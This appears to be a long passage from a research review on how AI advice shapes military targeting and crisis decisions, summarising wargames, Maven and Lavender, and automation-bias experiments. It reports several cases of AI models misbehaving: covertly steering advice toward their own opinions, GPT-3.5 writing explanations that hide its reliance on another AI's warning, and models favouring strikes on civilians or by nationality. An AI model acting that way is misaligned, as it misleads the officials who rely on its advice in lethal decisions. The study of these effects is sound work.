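A model that plays a national leader may behave differently from one that advises a leader, partly because the game gives it a character to play. In the nearest direct test, which comes from business, Barkett, Long and Kröger (*Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, 2025) asked OpenAI's o4-mini about investing in a company division that was losing money. As an adviser, the model never supported an executive's plan to put more money into the division. As the executive responsible for the original investment, it gave the division only $4.65 million of the $20 million available (23%). But when the prompt described an executive whose savings, reputation and family finances depended on the division, the model gave it 69% of the money on average. The personal pressures in the prompt changed the model's behaviour far more than the switch from adviser to decision maker.

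Payne's games also gave the leaders personalities, one of them fond of risk, which may have made the models more forceful than they would be if simply asked for advice. But the advisory role does not guarantee restraint, since the models that recommended launching in Touchent's test were advisers. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) compares the side models take when forced to choose with the advice they give on the same question, and concludes that they covertly steer their advice toward their own opinions. It is uncertain how far this applies to war, because the paper's questions include matters as minor as whether to stand up as soon as a plane lands.

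### When a new model replaces the old one

Companies replace models faster than researchers can study them. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) presented Jensen and colleagues' benchmark to the public on 3 December 2026, with results for GPT-5.2, while *Advising or Convincing?* had already tested GPT-5.6 the month before. (Scale AI, which built the benchmark with CSIS, also supplies planning software to the US military. It says that AI should not make nuclear decisions.)

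Newer models still have leanings, which can differ even between models from the same company. Fitoussi (2026), in *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, describes an informal test in which a leader could save 1,000 of their own civilians only by launching a strike that would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude Sonnet 5.5 ordered the strike in 27 of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were Chinese and in none when they were American. Claude Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern.

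Old results are therefore a reason to test a new model but cannot replace that testing. Jensen and colleagues recommend testing each system with the instructions, documents and tools it will have in actual use. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, goes further and argues that no wargame involving language models should inform policy or crisis response without a safety case that others can audit. Until one exists, Matlin would use such games only to look for faults in the models.

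### How a model's lean could reach a decision

A model's tendency to favour force or restraint can affect a decision only if people ask it for advice or let it describe the threat. The US military is already developing systems for this. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists several, including Thunderforge and Defense Llama, which propose courses of action to planners. Drinkall also ran 90 simulated conflicts, in which Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.5 strikes on civilian targets per simulation and Gemini 2.5 chose 0.9. A military's choice of model may therefore affect how readily it is advised to use force.

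A model's lean also affects a decision only if the user's instructions and any checks by other staff don't remove it. The person receiving the advice must be close enough to the threshold for acting that the advice could change their decision, because people usually move less than halfway toward an adviser's estimate.

A model's strong bias toward one option does less harm if the person using it knows about the bias. Suppose a model recommends firing on 90% of real attackers but also on 80% of harmless vehicles. After one alarm, the commander in the vehicle example puts the chance of a real threat at 15%. A recommendation to fire should raise that only to 17%, because the model also recommends firing on most harmless vehicles. A recommendation to wait is more informative and should lower it to 8%. A commander who did not know how often the model recommends firing on harmless vehicles might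 treat its advice to fire as strong support for the alarm. Researchers cannot measure that rate in simulated crises, because there is no correct answer to check the advice against.

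## Experiments on identifying targets with machine advice

Researchers can measure whether a machine's advice makes people better or worse at identifying targets, because there is a right answer to whether an aircraft is friendly or a building holds enemy fighters. This matters in current wars, because the American and Israeli militaries already use software that recommends targets.

### Maven, Minab and Lavender

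The US military's Maven Smart System combines data from many sources and uses computer vision to help identify targets. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that Maven allowed 20 people in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps to do targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. According to Georgia Tech (2026), the military has used Maven together with Anthropic's Claude to select and prioritise targets in Iran. American forces hit 1,000 targets there in the first 24 hours of the war that began on 28 February 2026.

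That is an average of one target every 86 seconds. The average doesn't show how long anyone spent checking each target, because many people work at once and planners may have chosen some targets in advance. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, wrote in March that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He also said AI could do in seconds work that used to take hours or days.

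On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site as a target. Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026) summarises Bloomberg's account of an unreleased Pentagon review. Officials involved in the review listed overreliance on AI as one of several contributing causes, along with flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images and staff cuts, so Erfan's headline overstates their claim. Chennamkulath's *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026) explains that the site had changed but the military's record of it was out of date.

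An analyst without AI could have made the same mistake from the same old record. Maven would have made a difference if its recommendation led someone to skip a check, or if it produced targets faster than people could check them. Nobody has publicly established that either happened. In late October the Pentagon had still not published its inquiry, and David Petraeus, a retired general, could say only that he believed a human had made the final decision.

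The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) reports that Central Command has since tightened its procedures and now uses AI more to verify intelligence. This will help if the second check uses newer or separate data, because two programs that use the same outdated record will make the same mistake.

The dispute over Israel's Lavender system is about how people used its output. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) says the system ranks individuals by how likely they are to pose a threat and flags those with the highest scores for possible lethal action. Most public information about it comes from reporters' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. Critics see it as part of a system that automates killing. *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza* (2026) cites findings that digital tools the Israeli military uses in Gaza rely on faulty data and inexact approximations.

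Early reports said that officers had only seconds to decide on each of Lavender's suggestions. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) think this was probably wrong. Drawing on a later Washington Post investigation, they argue that the use of Lavender reflected how much certainty Israeli commanders required before a strike.

The two accounts describe different failures. Officers who approve a name in seconds may be trusting the machine too much, while commanders who accept a low score may fully understand the machine and have chosen a low threshold for action. If a score of 60% really means a 60% chance that the person is a fighter, a commander who strikes at that score will hit the wrong person up to 40% of the time, even without automation bias. Better checking of the scores would not solve that problem, because the threshold is too low.

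### A robot that disagreed at random

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested how easily a machine can change a person's mind about a target. Participants played the operator of an armed drone. In each of 12 trials, they saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, four with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried.

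A robot then gave its opinion. It had told participants that it could process images but might be wrong. It actually had no access to the images, and it disagreed with each person in half of the trials, regardless of whether the person was right. Participants identified the target again and then chose whether to fire a missile or withdraw. They never learned whether they had been right. The instructions said that sparing an enemy would also lead to civilian deaths, so always withdrawing was not a safe strategy.

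| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 students | 423 US adults, online |
| Accuracy of first identifications | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Reversed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed their identification when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Made a missile decision at odds with their first identification when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

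The lower accuracy figures apply only to trials in which the robot disagreed. When it agreed, almost everyone kept their answer, so accuracy would have stayed near its starting level. Over all trials, accuracy would have fallen to about 63% in the first experiment and 53% in the second, compared with 50% for guessing.

The robot's appearance made little difference. In the first experiment, a life-sized robot in the room had no more influence than a projection of the same robot on a screen. In the second, people reversed 67.9% of their identifications when a humanlike robot disagreed and 65.1% when a plain machine disagreed through a text box. People who thought the robot was more intelligent were more likely to change their answers, which suggests that they trusted its competence and were not just being polite.

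Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, and the students did trust the robot more than its accuracy justified. But without learning the right answers, they had little chance of discovering that it was guessing. A robot that was as accurate as the students, and made its mistakes independently of theirs, would have disagreed with them about 40% of the time, or in roughly five of the 12 trials. This one disagreed in six. The students were also unsure of themselves. Their initial confidence averaged 55 on a 100-point scale, and those who deferred to the robot had been less confident than those who did not.

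The effect on confidence is harder to justify as a sensible response to a difficult task. When the robot agreed, people who kept their answer became about 16 points more confident, although its agreement was no evidence that they were right. A commander who already thinks the vehicle is hostile could become more confident in the same way, and might then see no reason to send a patrol.

In both experiments, people were more likely to change their answer if they had first said "enemy" than if they had first said "ally". The researchers' statistical models imply that the odds of reversing an identification were about 1.6 times as high after "enemy". In the first experiment, that corresponds to reversing roughly 64% of "enemy" answers and 52% of "ally" answers after a disagreement. The difference was larger for the final decision about the missile, where the odds of a reversal were more than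 twice as high after "enemy", so people were more easily persuaded against a strike than in favour of one.

Holbrook and colleagues attribute this to a reluctance to kill, even in a simulation. Omission bias would have the same effect. Alternatively, people may have said "enemy" more often when they were unsure, which would make those answers easier to abandon. The statistical models controlled for whether the first answer was right but not for how confident the person was.

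People often switched to the robot's answer, and they switched somewhat more often from "enemy" to "ally" than from "ally" to "enemy". If the robot contradicted 100 answers of each kind, people would change about 64 of the "enemy" answers and 52 of the "ally" answers, leaving 12 fewer "enemy" answers overall. This lean toward restraint offers little protection to civilians, because people still accepted about half of the robot's suggestions that an ally was an enemy.

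A machine that labels targets hostile too often could easily reverse the balance. Suppose that, in 200 disagreements, it contradicts 150 "ally" answers and only 50 "enemy" answers. At the same rates, people would change 78 answers to "enemy" and 32 to "ally", which adds 46 apparent enemies. The machine's bias would then mainly determine the direction of the shift, even though people were more reluctant to change an answer when the change meant killing.

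### Nine thousand people and some aeroplanes

Holbrook and colleagues' participants had to rely on a fleeting memory, so they had little evidence of their own to weigh against the robot's opinion. Horowitz and Kahn gave participants more evidence in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; published in a journal in 2024), which surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants used an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they made ten identifications in 7 or 10 seconds each, with some of the features partly or completely hidden.

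In most trials, participants then received a suggestion and could change their answer. The suggestion came from an AI or a human analyst, described either as having had "extensive testing and training" or as still being tested and trained. The researchers also randomised whether the suggestion was right.

People changed 23% of their answers after receiving a suggestion, but this figure includes trials in which the suggestion matched their first answer. With two possible answers and suggestions that are right half the time, about half of the suggestions will contradict the person's first answer, however skilled the person is. If people rarely changed an answer that matched the suggestion, they changed about 46% of those that didn't. That is still lower than the rates in Holbrook and colleagues' robot experiments, but much closer to them than 23%.

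Horowitz and Kahn mainly wanted to know how knowledge of AI affects people's use of it. They combined people's knowledge, familiarity and experience with AI into one score. People with the lowest scores changed about 20% of their answers after AI advice, compared with 25% for those with moderate scores and 16% for those with the highest. They interpret this as aversion among people who know nothing about AI, overreliance among those who know a little, and better judgement among those who know most.

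The curve shows only how often people switched their answers. The advice was right half the time, no better than chance, so ignoring it and looking carefully at the aircraft was a correct response. A low rate of switching among people who know nothing about AI is not clear evidence of algorithm aversion, because they may have been right to keep their answers. Horowitz and Kahn report that, among people who had done poorly in practice, those who knew more about AI used its advice more accurately. This finding supports their view of the upper end of the curve better than the switching rates do.

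People who got every practice round wrong changed more than 25% of their answers after AI advice, compared with 18% for those who got every round right. Describing the AI as extensively tested raised the rate of switching answers by less than two percentage points on average, and had more effect on people who already trusted AI.

Horowitz and Kahn do not report whether people switched more often to "enemy" or to "friendly". Their results therefore show how often people moved toward an adviser's answer, but not whether the advice would have led to more or fewer shots. This gap is serious for anyone worried about escalation, because the same rate of switching could come from people accepting all "friendly" advice and rejecting all "enemy" advice, or from the reverse.

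### Cadets at West Point

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main results come from the easier trials, where people could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's suggestion.

| | Public | Cadets |
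|---|---|---|
| Easier trials with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all these trials | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of trials where the advice was wrong (adjusted) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not switch when the advice was right, as a share of all these trials | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The headline figures of 9.0% and 3.9% understate how often wrong advice misled people, because they include trials in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, cadets followed it in about one in twelve answers, and the public in nearly one in five. These figures allow for differences in age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

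The cadets' advantage may be even larger than this. Wrong advice can mislead only people whose first answer was right, and cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with the public's 52%. If cadets were also more accurate in the timed trials, they had more correct answers that wrong advice could change, yet they changed fewer of them.

Kahn and colleagues call the figures in the last row algorithm aversion, and conclude that both groups were much more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. The number of trials makes this doubtful. They say they limited the analysis to cases where the AI contradicted the person's first answer. But the cadets made 2,360 identifications, 44% of them with AI advice, and half of the trials were easy. That gives about 519 easy trials with advice, almost exactly the 516 in the table, so the analysis seems to include people who already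 agreed with the AI.

If the advice was right in about half of the 516 trials, the cadets kept their answer in almost nine out of ten of those cases. Most of them had probably already identified the aircraft correctly, since they are unlikely to have rejected nearly all the good advice they received. The figure of about 45% therefore does not measure how often people reject correct advice.

The similarity between the two groups is misleading for the same reason. Cadets who kept their answers were more likely than members of the public who did so to have been right in the first place, so more of the public's unchanged answers must have been refusals of correct advice. If the difference in practice scores carried over to the timed trials, the cadets were better than the public at accepting correct advice as well as at resisting wrong advice.

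Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, whether it was an AI or a person, while the public barely distinguished between tested and untested advisers. Cadets were more enthusiastic than the public about AI's uses but more worried about its dangers, and less inclined to think it was more accurate than people.

Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the results suggest training could reduce automation bias in the military. The results are consistent with that, but the study did not compare trained cadets with untrained ones. West Point selects its students, fewer than half of those invited took part, and the public answered the survey in 2022, when people had less experience with AI. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove training was the cause. The finding also depends on only 20 cases in which cadets followed wrong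 advice.

As in the larger survey, the researchers did not separate switches to "enemy" from switches to "friendly". The cadets shifted less toward the machine's mistaken answers, but whether this would have made them more restrained depends on whether the machine mistook friendly targets for enemies or enemies for friendly targets.

### What senior officers say they trust

Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, who are much closer than cadets to deciding how an army uses AI. Each officer read nine descriptions of an AI system that the US Army was using in a large war and rated how much they trusted it. The survey was a *conjoint experiment*, meaning that several features of the descriptions varied at random so that Lushenko could estimate the effect of each. The features included the system's purpose and precision, how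 much control humans had over it, who regulated it, and how many civilians died.

On a scale from 0 to 1, officers' average trust was 0.70 for systems with the highest precision and 0.59 for those with the lowest. Their trust averaged 0.68 for collecting intelligence, about 0.07 higher than for carrying out strikes. They also trusted AI more when humans kept some control and when it came under international regulation. One officer wrote, "I also trust it more for operations other than strikes, like humanitarian relief."

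Lushenko argues that these answers contradict the idea that soldiers defer uncritically to machines. The answers do show that senior officers have reasons for trusting one system more than another. But the descriptions included how precise each system was and what had happened when the army used it, including how many people had died. An officer deciding about a real warning doesn't have that information. Someone who sincerely prefers a precise system can still follow an imprecise one if its errors are hard to see.

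The survey asked about trust but did not ask anyone to approve or reject an attack, so it did not measure any shift toward force or restraint.

### A copy of a real targeting system

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published online in July by the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, comes closer to a real decision. Researchers built a detailed copy of an AI decision-support system for military targeting and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*, reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Features that explained the system's recommendations reduced the aversion.

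*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes what appears to be the same research, which Shereshevsky carried out with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the system. The difference disappeared when the information was more detailed. Shereshevsky says the researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

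Of these five studies, this one gives the clearest evidence of a shift toward restraint. Participants were deciding whether to approve a strike, so doubting the machine made them more likely to hold back. They doubted it most when the strike would do the most harm to bystanders, which fits the reluctance Holbrook and colleagues' participants showed when the robot urged them to attack.

The detailed information may instead have closed the gap by making people trust the machine more, which would have led them to approve more strikes. As with the citations that doctors saw, whether this would help depends on the machine's accuracy.

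Soldiers can prefer intelligence from people and still show automation bias. Suppose a third of recommended targets are wrong, whether a person or a machine finds them. Soldiers who approve every target from a human officer and nine out of ten from the machine prefer the human source, but they still approve far too many of the machine's targets. Comparing the two sources can't reveal this. An experiment would need targets for which the correct answer is known, including some deliberately wrong recommendations, to test whether soldiers catch the errors.

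The Israeli experiments can be consistent with the robot experiments because they made different comparisons. Holbrook and colleagues tested a machine's opinion against people's own uncertain judgement, and found that people often deferred to the machine. *Black Box Warfare* compared a machine with a human adviser, whom people preferred. A person may well follow a machine most of the time and still follow a trusted colleague more often.

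### More targets to approve

Experiments like these measure how people judge one target at a time, but a machine can also change how many targets they have to judge. Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany argue that this could make war more destructive even if every strike is lawful. The laws of war allow armed forces to attack enemy fighters but don't require them to attack every one they find. In practice, the time it takes to find targets has helped limit the number of strikes.

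Shereshevsky gives the example of human analysts who find 100 legitimate targets in a year and an AI system that finds 50 in a day. If officers approved 90% of the analysts' targets but only 50% of the system's because they distrust the machine, they would approve 90 strikes a year with the analysts and 9,125 with the AI. The measure in *Black Box Warfare* would class these officers as averse to the algorithm, even though they would approve about a hundred times as many strikes with it.

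If a tenth of the approved targets were civilian in both cases, the number of mistaken strikes would rise from 9 to more than 900. Officers could avoid that increase only by becoming far more accurate or by rejecting more than 99% of the system's proposed targets to keep approved strikes to 90 or fewer.

Shereshevsky presents the argument about scale as theory, and it is uncertain how much of the increase would happen in a real war. An army may have too few missiles or aircraft to attack everything on the list, or it might have attacked just as many places without the software but chosen them less carefully.

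## Experiments on striking, waiting or asking for more information

An official in a crisis can often ask for more information instead of striking or waiting. Researchers have run only a few experiments on how AI affects that choice, and the results seem to conflict. In a simulated nuclear crisis, people whose AI adviser had a good record struck first more than three times as often as people with no AI. In simulations with security professionals, most participants became more hesitant when an AI directed the threat or had the authority to make decisions.

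### Five crises with North Korea

For the undergraduate thesis *AI-nuclear integration*, Tao put 113 people in a position much like Petrov's. They worked through five hypothetical crises between the United States and North Korea, each with 25 warning indicators. Some were reassuring and others alarming, such as a sudden near-silence in communications that might mean a switch to secure channels before an attack. In each crisis, participants had 1 minute and 45 seconds to estimate the chance that North Korea would launch and decide whether to strike first. After each of the first four crises, they learned whether North Korea had launched.

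Two of the three groups also saw risk assessments. They believed these came from a language model trained on military data, but Tao controlled the content. For one group, the assessments roughly matched the outcome in all four practice crises. For the other group, one of the four was plainly wrong, because it rated the risk as high when the indicators pointed to a low one.

The test came in the fifth crisis, where the indicators looked mild but the AI estimated a 67% chance of an attack and recommended striking first.

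| | Struck first in the test crisis | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 8.8% | 3 of 34 |
| AI with a good record | 31.4% | 11 of 35 |
| AI that had failed once | 9.1% | 4 of 44 |

(Tao's summary gives the percentages. The counts are the only ones that fit them and add up to 113.)

The first two groups differed by about eight strikes. With groups this small, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 40 percentage points.

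The AI with a good record also raised people's own estimates of the risk, so at least part of its influence came from changing how likely an attack seemed. Those estimates were closely related to what people did. Across the experiment, participants tended to strike once they put the chance of an attack above about 61%, and a model using only their estimates correctly classified 89% of their decisions. (The thresholds of 58% and 57% in the vehicle example and the first-strike game are close to this only by coincidence, because they follow from invented losses.)

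The AI's figure of 67% is above the 61% threshold, so anyone who simply adopted it would tend to strike. But a person who would otherwise have put the chance at 20% would have to move 41 of the 47 points toward the AI's figure to reach 61%. That is a weight of advice of about 0.87, compared with an average of between 0.3 and 0.5 in other studies. The extra strikes therefore probably came from a minority who accepted the figure almost completely, while most people gave it less weight or ignored it. The recommendation may also have made some people willing to strike at a lower risk, but we can't tell from a single threshold for all participants.

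Tao calls the result automation bias. The AI's assessment supposedly used only the 25 indicators that participants could also see, so it was worth following only if the AI could interpret them better than they could. Participants had some reason to think it could, because it had matched four outcomes. But an AI that guessed "high" or "low" at random would match all four one time in 16, so the four matches were very weak evidence on which to start a nuclear war.

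After a single failure, the AI no longer had a detectable effect on either strikes or risk estimates. The failure prepared people unusually well for the test, because in both cases the AI gave a high rating to mild indicators. Tao did not include a crisis in which the AI was right and the indicators were misleading. People who had learned to dismiss the AI's high ratings might have missed an attack in such a crisis, so their restraint in the test doesn't show that they had become better at telling real threats from false ones.

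The participants were also very different from the people who would make such a decision. Their average age was 27, and 68% said they had no significant relevant expertise. Only 7% had expertise in nuclear security. Tao gives reasons why real officials might defer less to an AI, including that they would try harder when the stakes are high and be more reluctant to use nuclear weapons. But they might defer more, because they would be under more stress and might have had years of good experience with the system instead of four practice rounds.

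### The same survey with language models

Tao also gave the survey to two language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, running each ten times in each condition. Without AI advice, neither model struck in the test crisis. When the advising AI had a good record, GPT-3.5 struck in nine of ten runs and GPT-4 in four of ten. Newer models have replaced both, and ten runs give only a rough estimate. Still, the results are a reason to test whether a model used to check another model's warnings simply defers to them.

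GPT-3.5 was more forceful than people overall and began to strike at a lower perceived risk, about 54%. At an estimated risk of 57%, GPT-3.5 would therefore tend to strike where a person would tend to wait. In three of the five crises, the two models gave higher average risk estimates than people from the same data.

GPT-3.5's explanations were also misleading. For five of its nine strikes, it wrote that the indicators looked dangerous and did not mention the AI's warning, but it had never struck when given those indicators alone. An officer who read such an explanation next to the warning might think there were two separate reasons to fear an attack, when the explanation had come from the warning.

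### Human and robot advisers

Tao's experiment had no group with a human adviser, so people might have followed a human analyst with the same record just as often. *Robots in the moral loop* (2025) compares human and robot assistants, but for a different kind of decision. In that study, 62 US military cadets spent three months in a simulated command centre, where either a person or a humanoid robot helped them gather intelligence and check targets.

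Afterwards, the cadets faced a wartime dilemma with five options, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers to save civilians to sacrificing all the civilians to save soldiers. They first answered without help. Their assistant then advised them in writing to minimise total deaths, which meant accepting more civilian deaths, and they answered again. Finally, the assistant advised them to minimise civilian deaths instead, and they answered a third time.

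After the first advice, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot assistant (49%) and 10 of the 21 with a human one (48%) changed their answers. Of those 30 cadets, 28 changed again after the same assistant gave the opposite advice, and 16 returned to their original answers.

Robots and humans appear to match, but with so few cadets the true difference between them could be about 25 percentage points either way. No cadets answered again without advice, so some may have changed their minds only because they had another chance to think. But if the finding applies to Tao's crisis, much of what looks like automation bias there may be ordinary deference to an adviser who has done well so far.

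The Israeli personnel in *Black Box Warfare*, by contrast, trusted human intelligence officers more than a machine when approving strikes. The cadets had worked with their robot for three months, and this familiarity may explain why they showed no such preference.

Advice from AI or humans may also have less influence when the choice has real consequences. The donation experiment by Maier and colleagues used real money, and neither kind of advice changed how much people gave. The strikes in Tao's survey and the deaths in the cadets' dilemma were hypothetical.

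### Professionals facing an AI-directed threat

Whyte (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the “Great Machine” Problem*, found restraint rather than the use of force that Tao had found. Christopher Whyte studies homeland security at Virginia Commonwealth University. The university's Wilder School says almost 700 emergency management and security professionals from the United States, Germany, the United Kingdom and Slovenia took part in his simulation, although the paper's abstract mentions only the United States.

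The professionals had to respond to a foreign government that was interfering in an election in their country. One group faced human hackers, another faced hackers aided by AI, and a third faced an AI program that was directing the whole operation.

The first two groups generally responded as they had been trained to. Participants who faced the AI-directed operation doubted their training, hesitated to act and were more likely to ask for additional intelligence. Whyte's abstract describes them as wary of overstepping and unwilling to be assertive.

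A small group of participants believed that AI could eventually replace their profession completely. When they faced the AI-directed threat, they took risks and made decisions that went against their training. Whyte calls this misplaced faith in the power of a single technology the "Great Machine" problem. His historical example is radio waves, which inventors tried to turn into death rays before scientists used them to build radar.

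Whyte could randomly assign people to a type of threat but not to a belief about AI, so those who expected AI to replace them may have differed from their colleagues in other ways. For example, people who already thought little of their training might be more likely both to expect replacement and to ignore what they had learned. The recklessness is therefore weaker evidence about the effects of AI than the hesitation.

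The two accounts also differ on when training matters. According to the abstract, participants' level of training influenced the effects of AI, except among those who expected to be replaced. The Wilder School says that experience and education made a difference against AI-assisted attacks but not against the AI-directed one. If the school is right, experience helps least against the type of attack that changes people's behaviour most. Both accounts give the direction of the effects but not their size, so the hesitation can't be compared with the more than threefold increase in strikes that Tao found.

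Whyte's later article, "Bolts from the blue", compared no AI, AI as a decision-support tool and AI with the authority to make decisions. According to the VCU Wilder School, this research involved two large simulations in which military and policy professionals faced a crisis with an unfamiliar AI system among their tools. Participants again hesitated, felt more uncertain and asked for more intelligence when the AI was in charge. When it was only a tactical aid, they behaved much as people do in a traditional crisis.

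Whyte attributes the hesitation to people's uncertainty about what the new system can do, who is really in command, and who is morally responsible for the result. He doubts that giving officials more exposure to AI will be enough to solve this.

Some of this hesitation may be decision inertia, if the professionals asked for another report only because they didn't know what else to do. During an election, waiting gives the interference more time to work.

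### Why the results differ

One possible explanation is the AI's role. Tao's AI advised the people making the decision, while the AI in Whyte's studies had its greatest effect when it was an opponent or a commander. It makes sense to take advice from a system with a good record but to slow down when facing an unfamiliar machine opponent. But the tactical aid in "Bolts from the blue" was also an adviser, and it hardly changed people's behaviour.

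The content of the advice may explain that difference. Tao's AI gave an alarming estimate when the indicators were mild, and recommended striking. An aid that organises information without recommending anything so drastic gives users less reason to change their decisions.

Recommending an action can affect users in a way that a probability alone does not. A user who sees only "67%" has to decide whether that is high enough to justify a strike. A recommendation already includes that judgement, based on the machine's threshold. A machine with GPT-3.5's threshold of 54% would recommend striking if it put the chance of an attack at 57%, but most of Tao's human participants would have waited if they had reached the same estimate themselves. Tao's participants saw the estimate and the recommendation together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. That would require one group who saw only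 the 67% and another who saw only the advice to strike.

The options available to participants may matter even more. Tao's participants could only strike or not strike, whereas Whyte's could ask for more intelligence. The vehicle example shows how the same belief can lead to different behaviour when that option is added. Suppose the commander can send a patrol that will find out for certain whether the vehicle is hostile, but the delay adds 10 to the loss whatever the patrol finds. The commander then fires only if the vehicle is hostile, so the expected loss from sending the patrol is 10 + 50p.

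| Chance of a real threat | Fire | Wait | Send the patrol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 67 | 15 | 18 |
| 67% | 57 | 67 | 44 |
| 90% | 52 | 90 | 55 |

Sending the patrol has the lowest expected loss when the chance of a threat is between 20% and about 86%. A commander who believes a machine's estimate of 67% should therefore fire if the only alternative is to wait, but should send the patrol if one is available. Some of Tao's 11 strikers might have asked for more information if they could have.

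Time pressure reduces the value of asking. If the delay adds more than about 29 to the loss, sending the patrol is never the best option, which leaves the commander to choose between firing and waiting. Tao's participants also had little time to check the AI's advice. They had 105 seconds for 25 indicators, or about four seconds each, and some of that time went to reading the AI's assessment and making a decision.

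However, AI does not always save time. Experts at a workshop on a simulated Taiwan crisis said that AI produces more information as well as sorting it, so officials would have to spend part of a crisis checking its output and weighing it against other sources (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). They also worried about groupthink, because an analyst might be reluctant to challenge a system that everyone else considers all-knowing. One participant compared this to having Henry Kissinger in the room. These are predictions, and the workshop did not test them against a group without AI.

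Expertise is another plausible explanation, because most of Tao's participants were novices and Whyte's were professionals. The West Point cadets whom Kahn and colleagues studied were less likely than the public to follow wrong advice about aircraft. But about half the military cadets in *Robots in the moral loop* changed their answers after one piece of advice. They may have been easier to persuade because their dilemma had no correct answer that training could help them find. To isolate the effect of expertise, researchers would need to give novices and professionals the same crisis and the same advice.

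### Uncertainty about a rival's AI

Not knowing what an AI could do made Whyte's professionals hold back, but it seems to have made some players more forceful in CSIS's 2023 crisis games. In those games, some players had an estimate of the rival's AI capabilities, while others knew only that it had AI.

The two groups were about equally forceful overall in the opening crisis, but players who knew the rival's capabilities chose the mildest actions 10 times, compared with 4 times for players who did not. Players who did not know the capabilities preferred moderate actions that might test how the rival would respond. These made up 60% of their choices, compared with 36% in the better-informed group.

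By the third round, the rival had attacked airfields, ports, satellites and early-warning radars. Players who knew its AI capabilities responded with limited strikes and tried to leave a way out of the conflict. Players without this knowledge chose a stronger conventional attack. They argued that escalating now would prevent something worse later, and that greater force would make up for what they did not know.

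The difference in the third round was statistically significant, but the finding is tentative because CSIS also compared the groups on at least five other measures and found no significant difference. If all six comparisons were independent and used the usual 5% standard, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 26%.

The CSIS result can still be consistent with Whyte's. Election interference usually leaves time for another intelligence report, but the CSIS players agreed by the third round that they were already at war, so waiting would have been much more dangerous. Uncertainty about AI may lead people to ask questions when delay does little harm and to use more force when they think waiting is too dangerous.

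### Wargames that include an AI

Military organisations have used AI in other games without measuring how it changed people's choices. War Room (2024), a US Army War College publication, describes an AI system that advised 23 two-star generals in a game about a humanitarian crisis in the Pacific. In its example, a student asked how long a mechanised infantry battalion would take to drive from a port to its objective. Such answers are useful to commanders but don't show whether AI makes them more forceful. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a game in which NATO defence attachés faced an AI opponent in the Arctic. The organisers were testing whether the AI could convincingly imitate a state and did not try to evaluate the attachés' decisions.

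*Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) offers some evidence of which advice people might accept. In December 2023, a human team and a separate team played by GPT-4 each managed the American response to the same simulated crisis in the Taiwan Strait. The crisis began when a US destroyer broke down and Chinese ships blocked attempts to help it. The human team threatened force, used offensive cyber operations and escorted ships through the strait. GPT-4 concentrated on diplomacy and defence.

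The human players did not see GPT-4's recommendations during the game, but said afterwards that they would probably have considered some of them, and often adopted them, if staff or an AI assistant had suggested them. These included plans for evacuation and humanitarian aid and a campaign to win public support. They were useful additions to the players' own plan, so accepting them doesn't show that the players would have agreed to replace threats with diplomacy. People may also find it easier to say that they would have taken good advice than to take it during a crisis.

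The team playing China attacked the Taiwanese-held islands of Kinmen and Matsu in its game against GPT-4, despite the model's restraint, but backed down against the human team. The human team had privately decided not to defend those islands by force, so the China team seems to have responded to the human team's threats rather than its plans. However, this was a single game, and the China team was made up of Americans who had not been fully separated from the human team's discussions.

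## Officials who receive machine risk scores and alerts

In field studies of judges and child-protection workers, machine risk scores have not consistently made officials more forceful or more restrained. In one trial, officials took stronger action in the cases with the highest scores. In another, judges' decisions hardly changed. In a third, workers' decisions followed the scores less closely, and children still came to less harm. Alerts about guns or planned attacks are harder to study because real threats are rare, and the best evidence about them comes from individual cases.

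### Weighing the same risk differently

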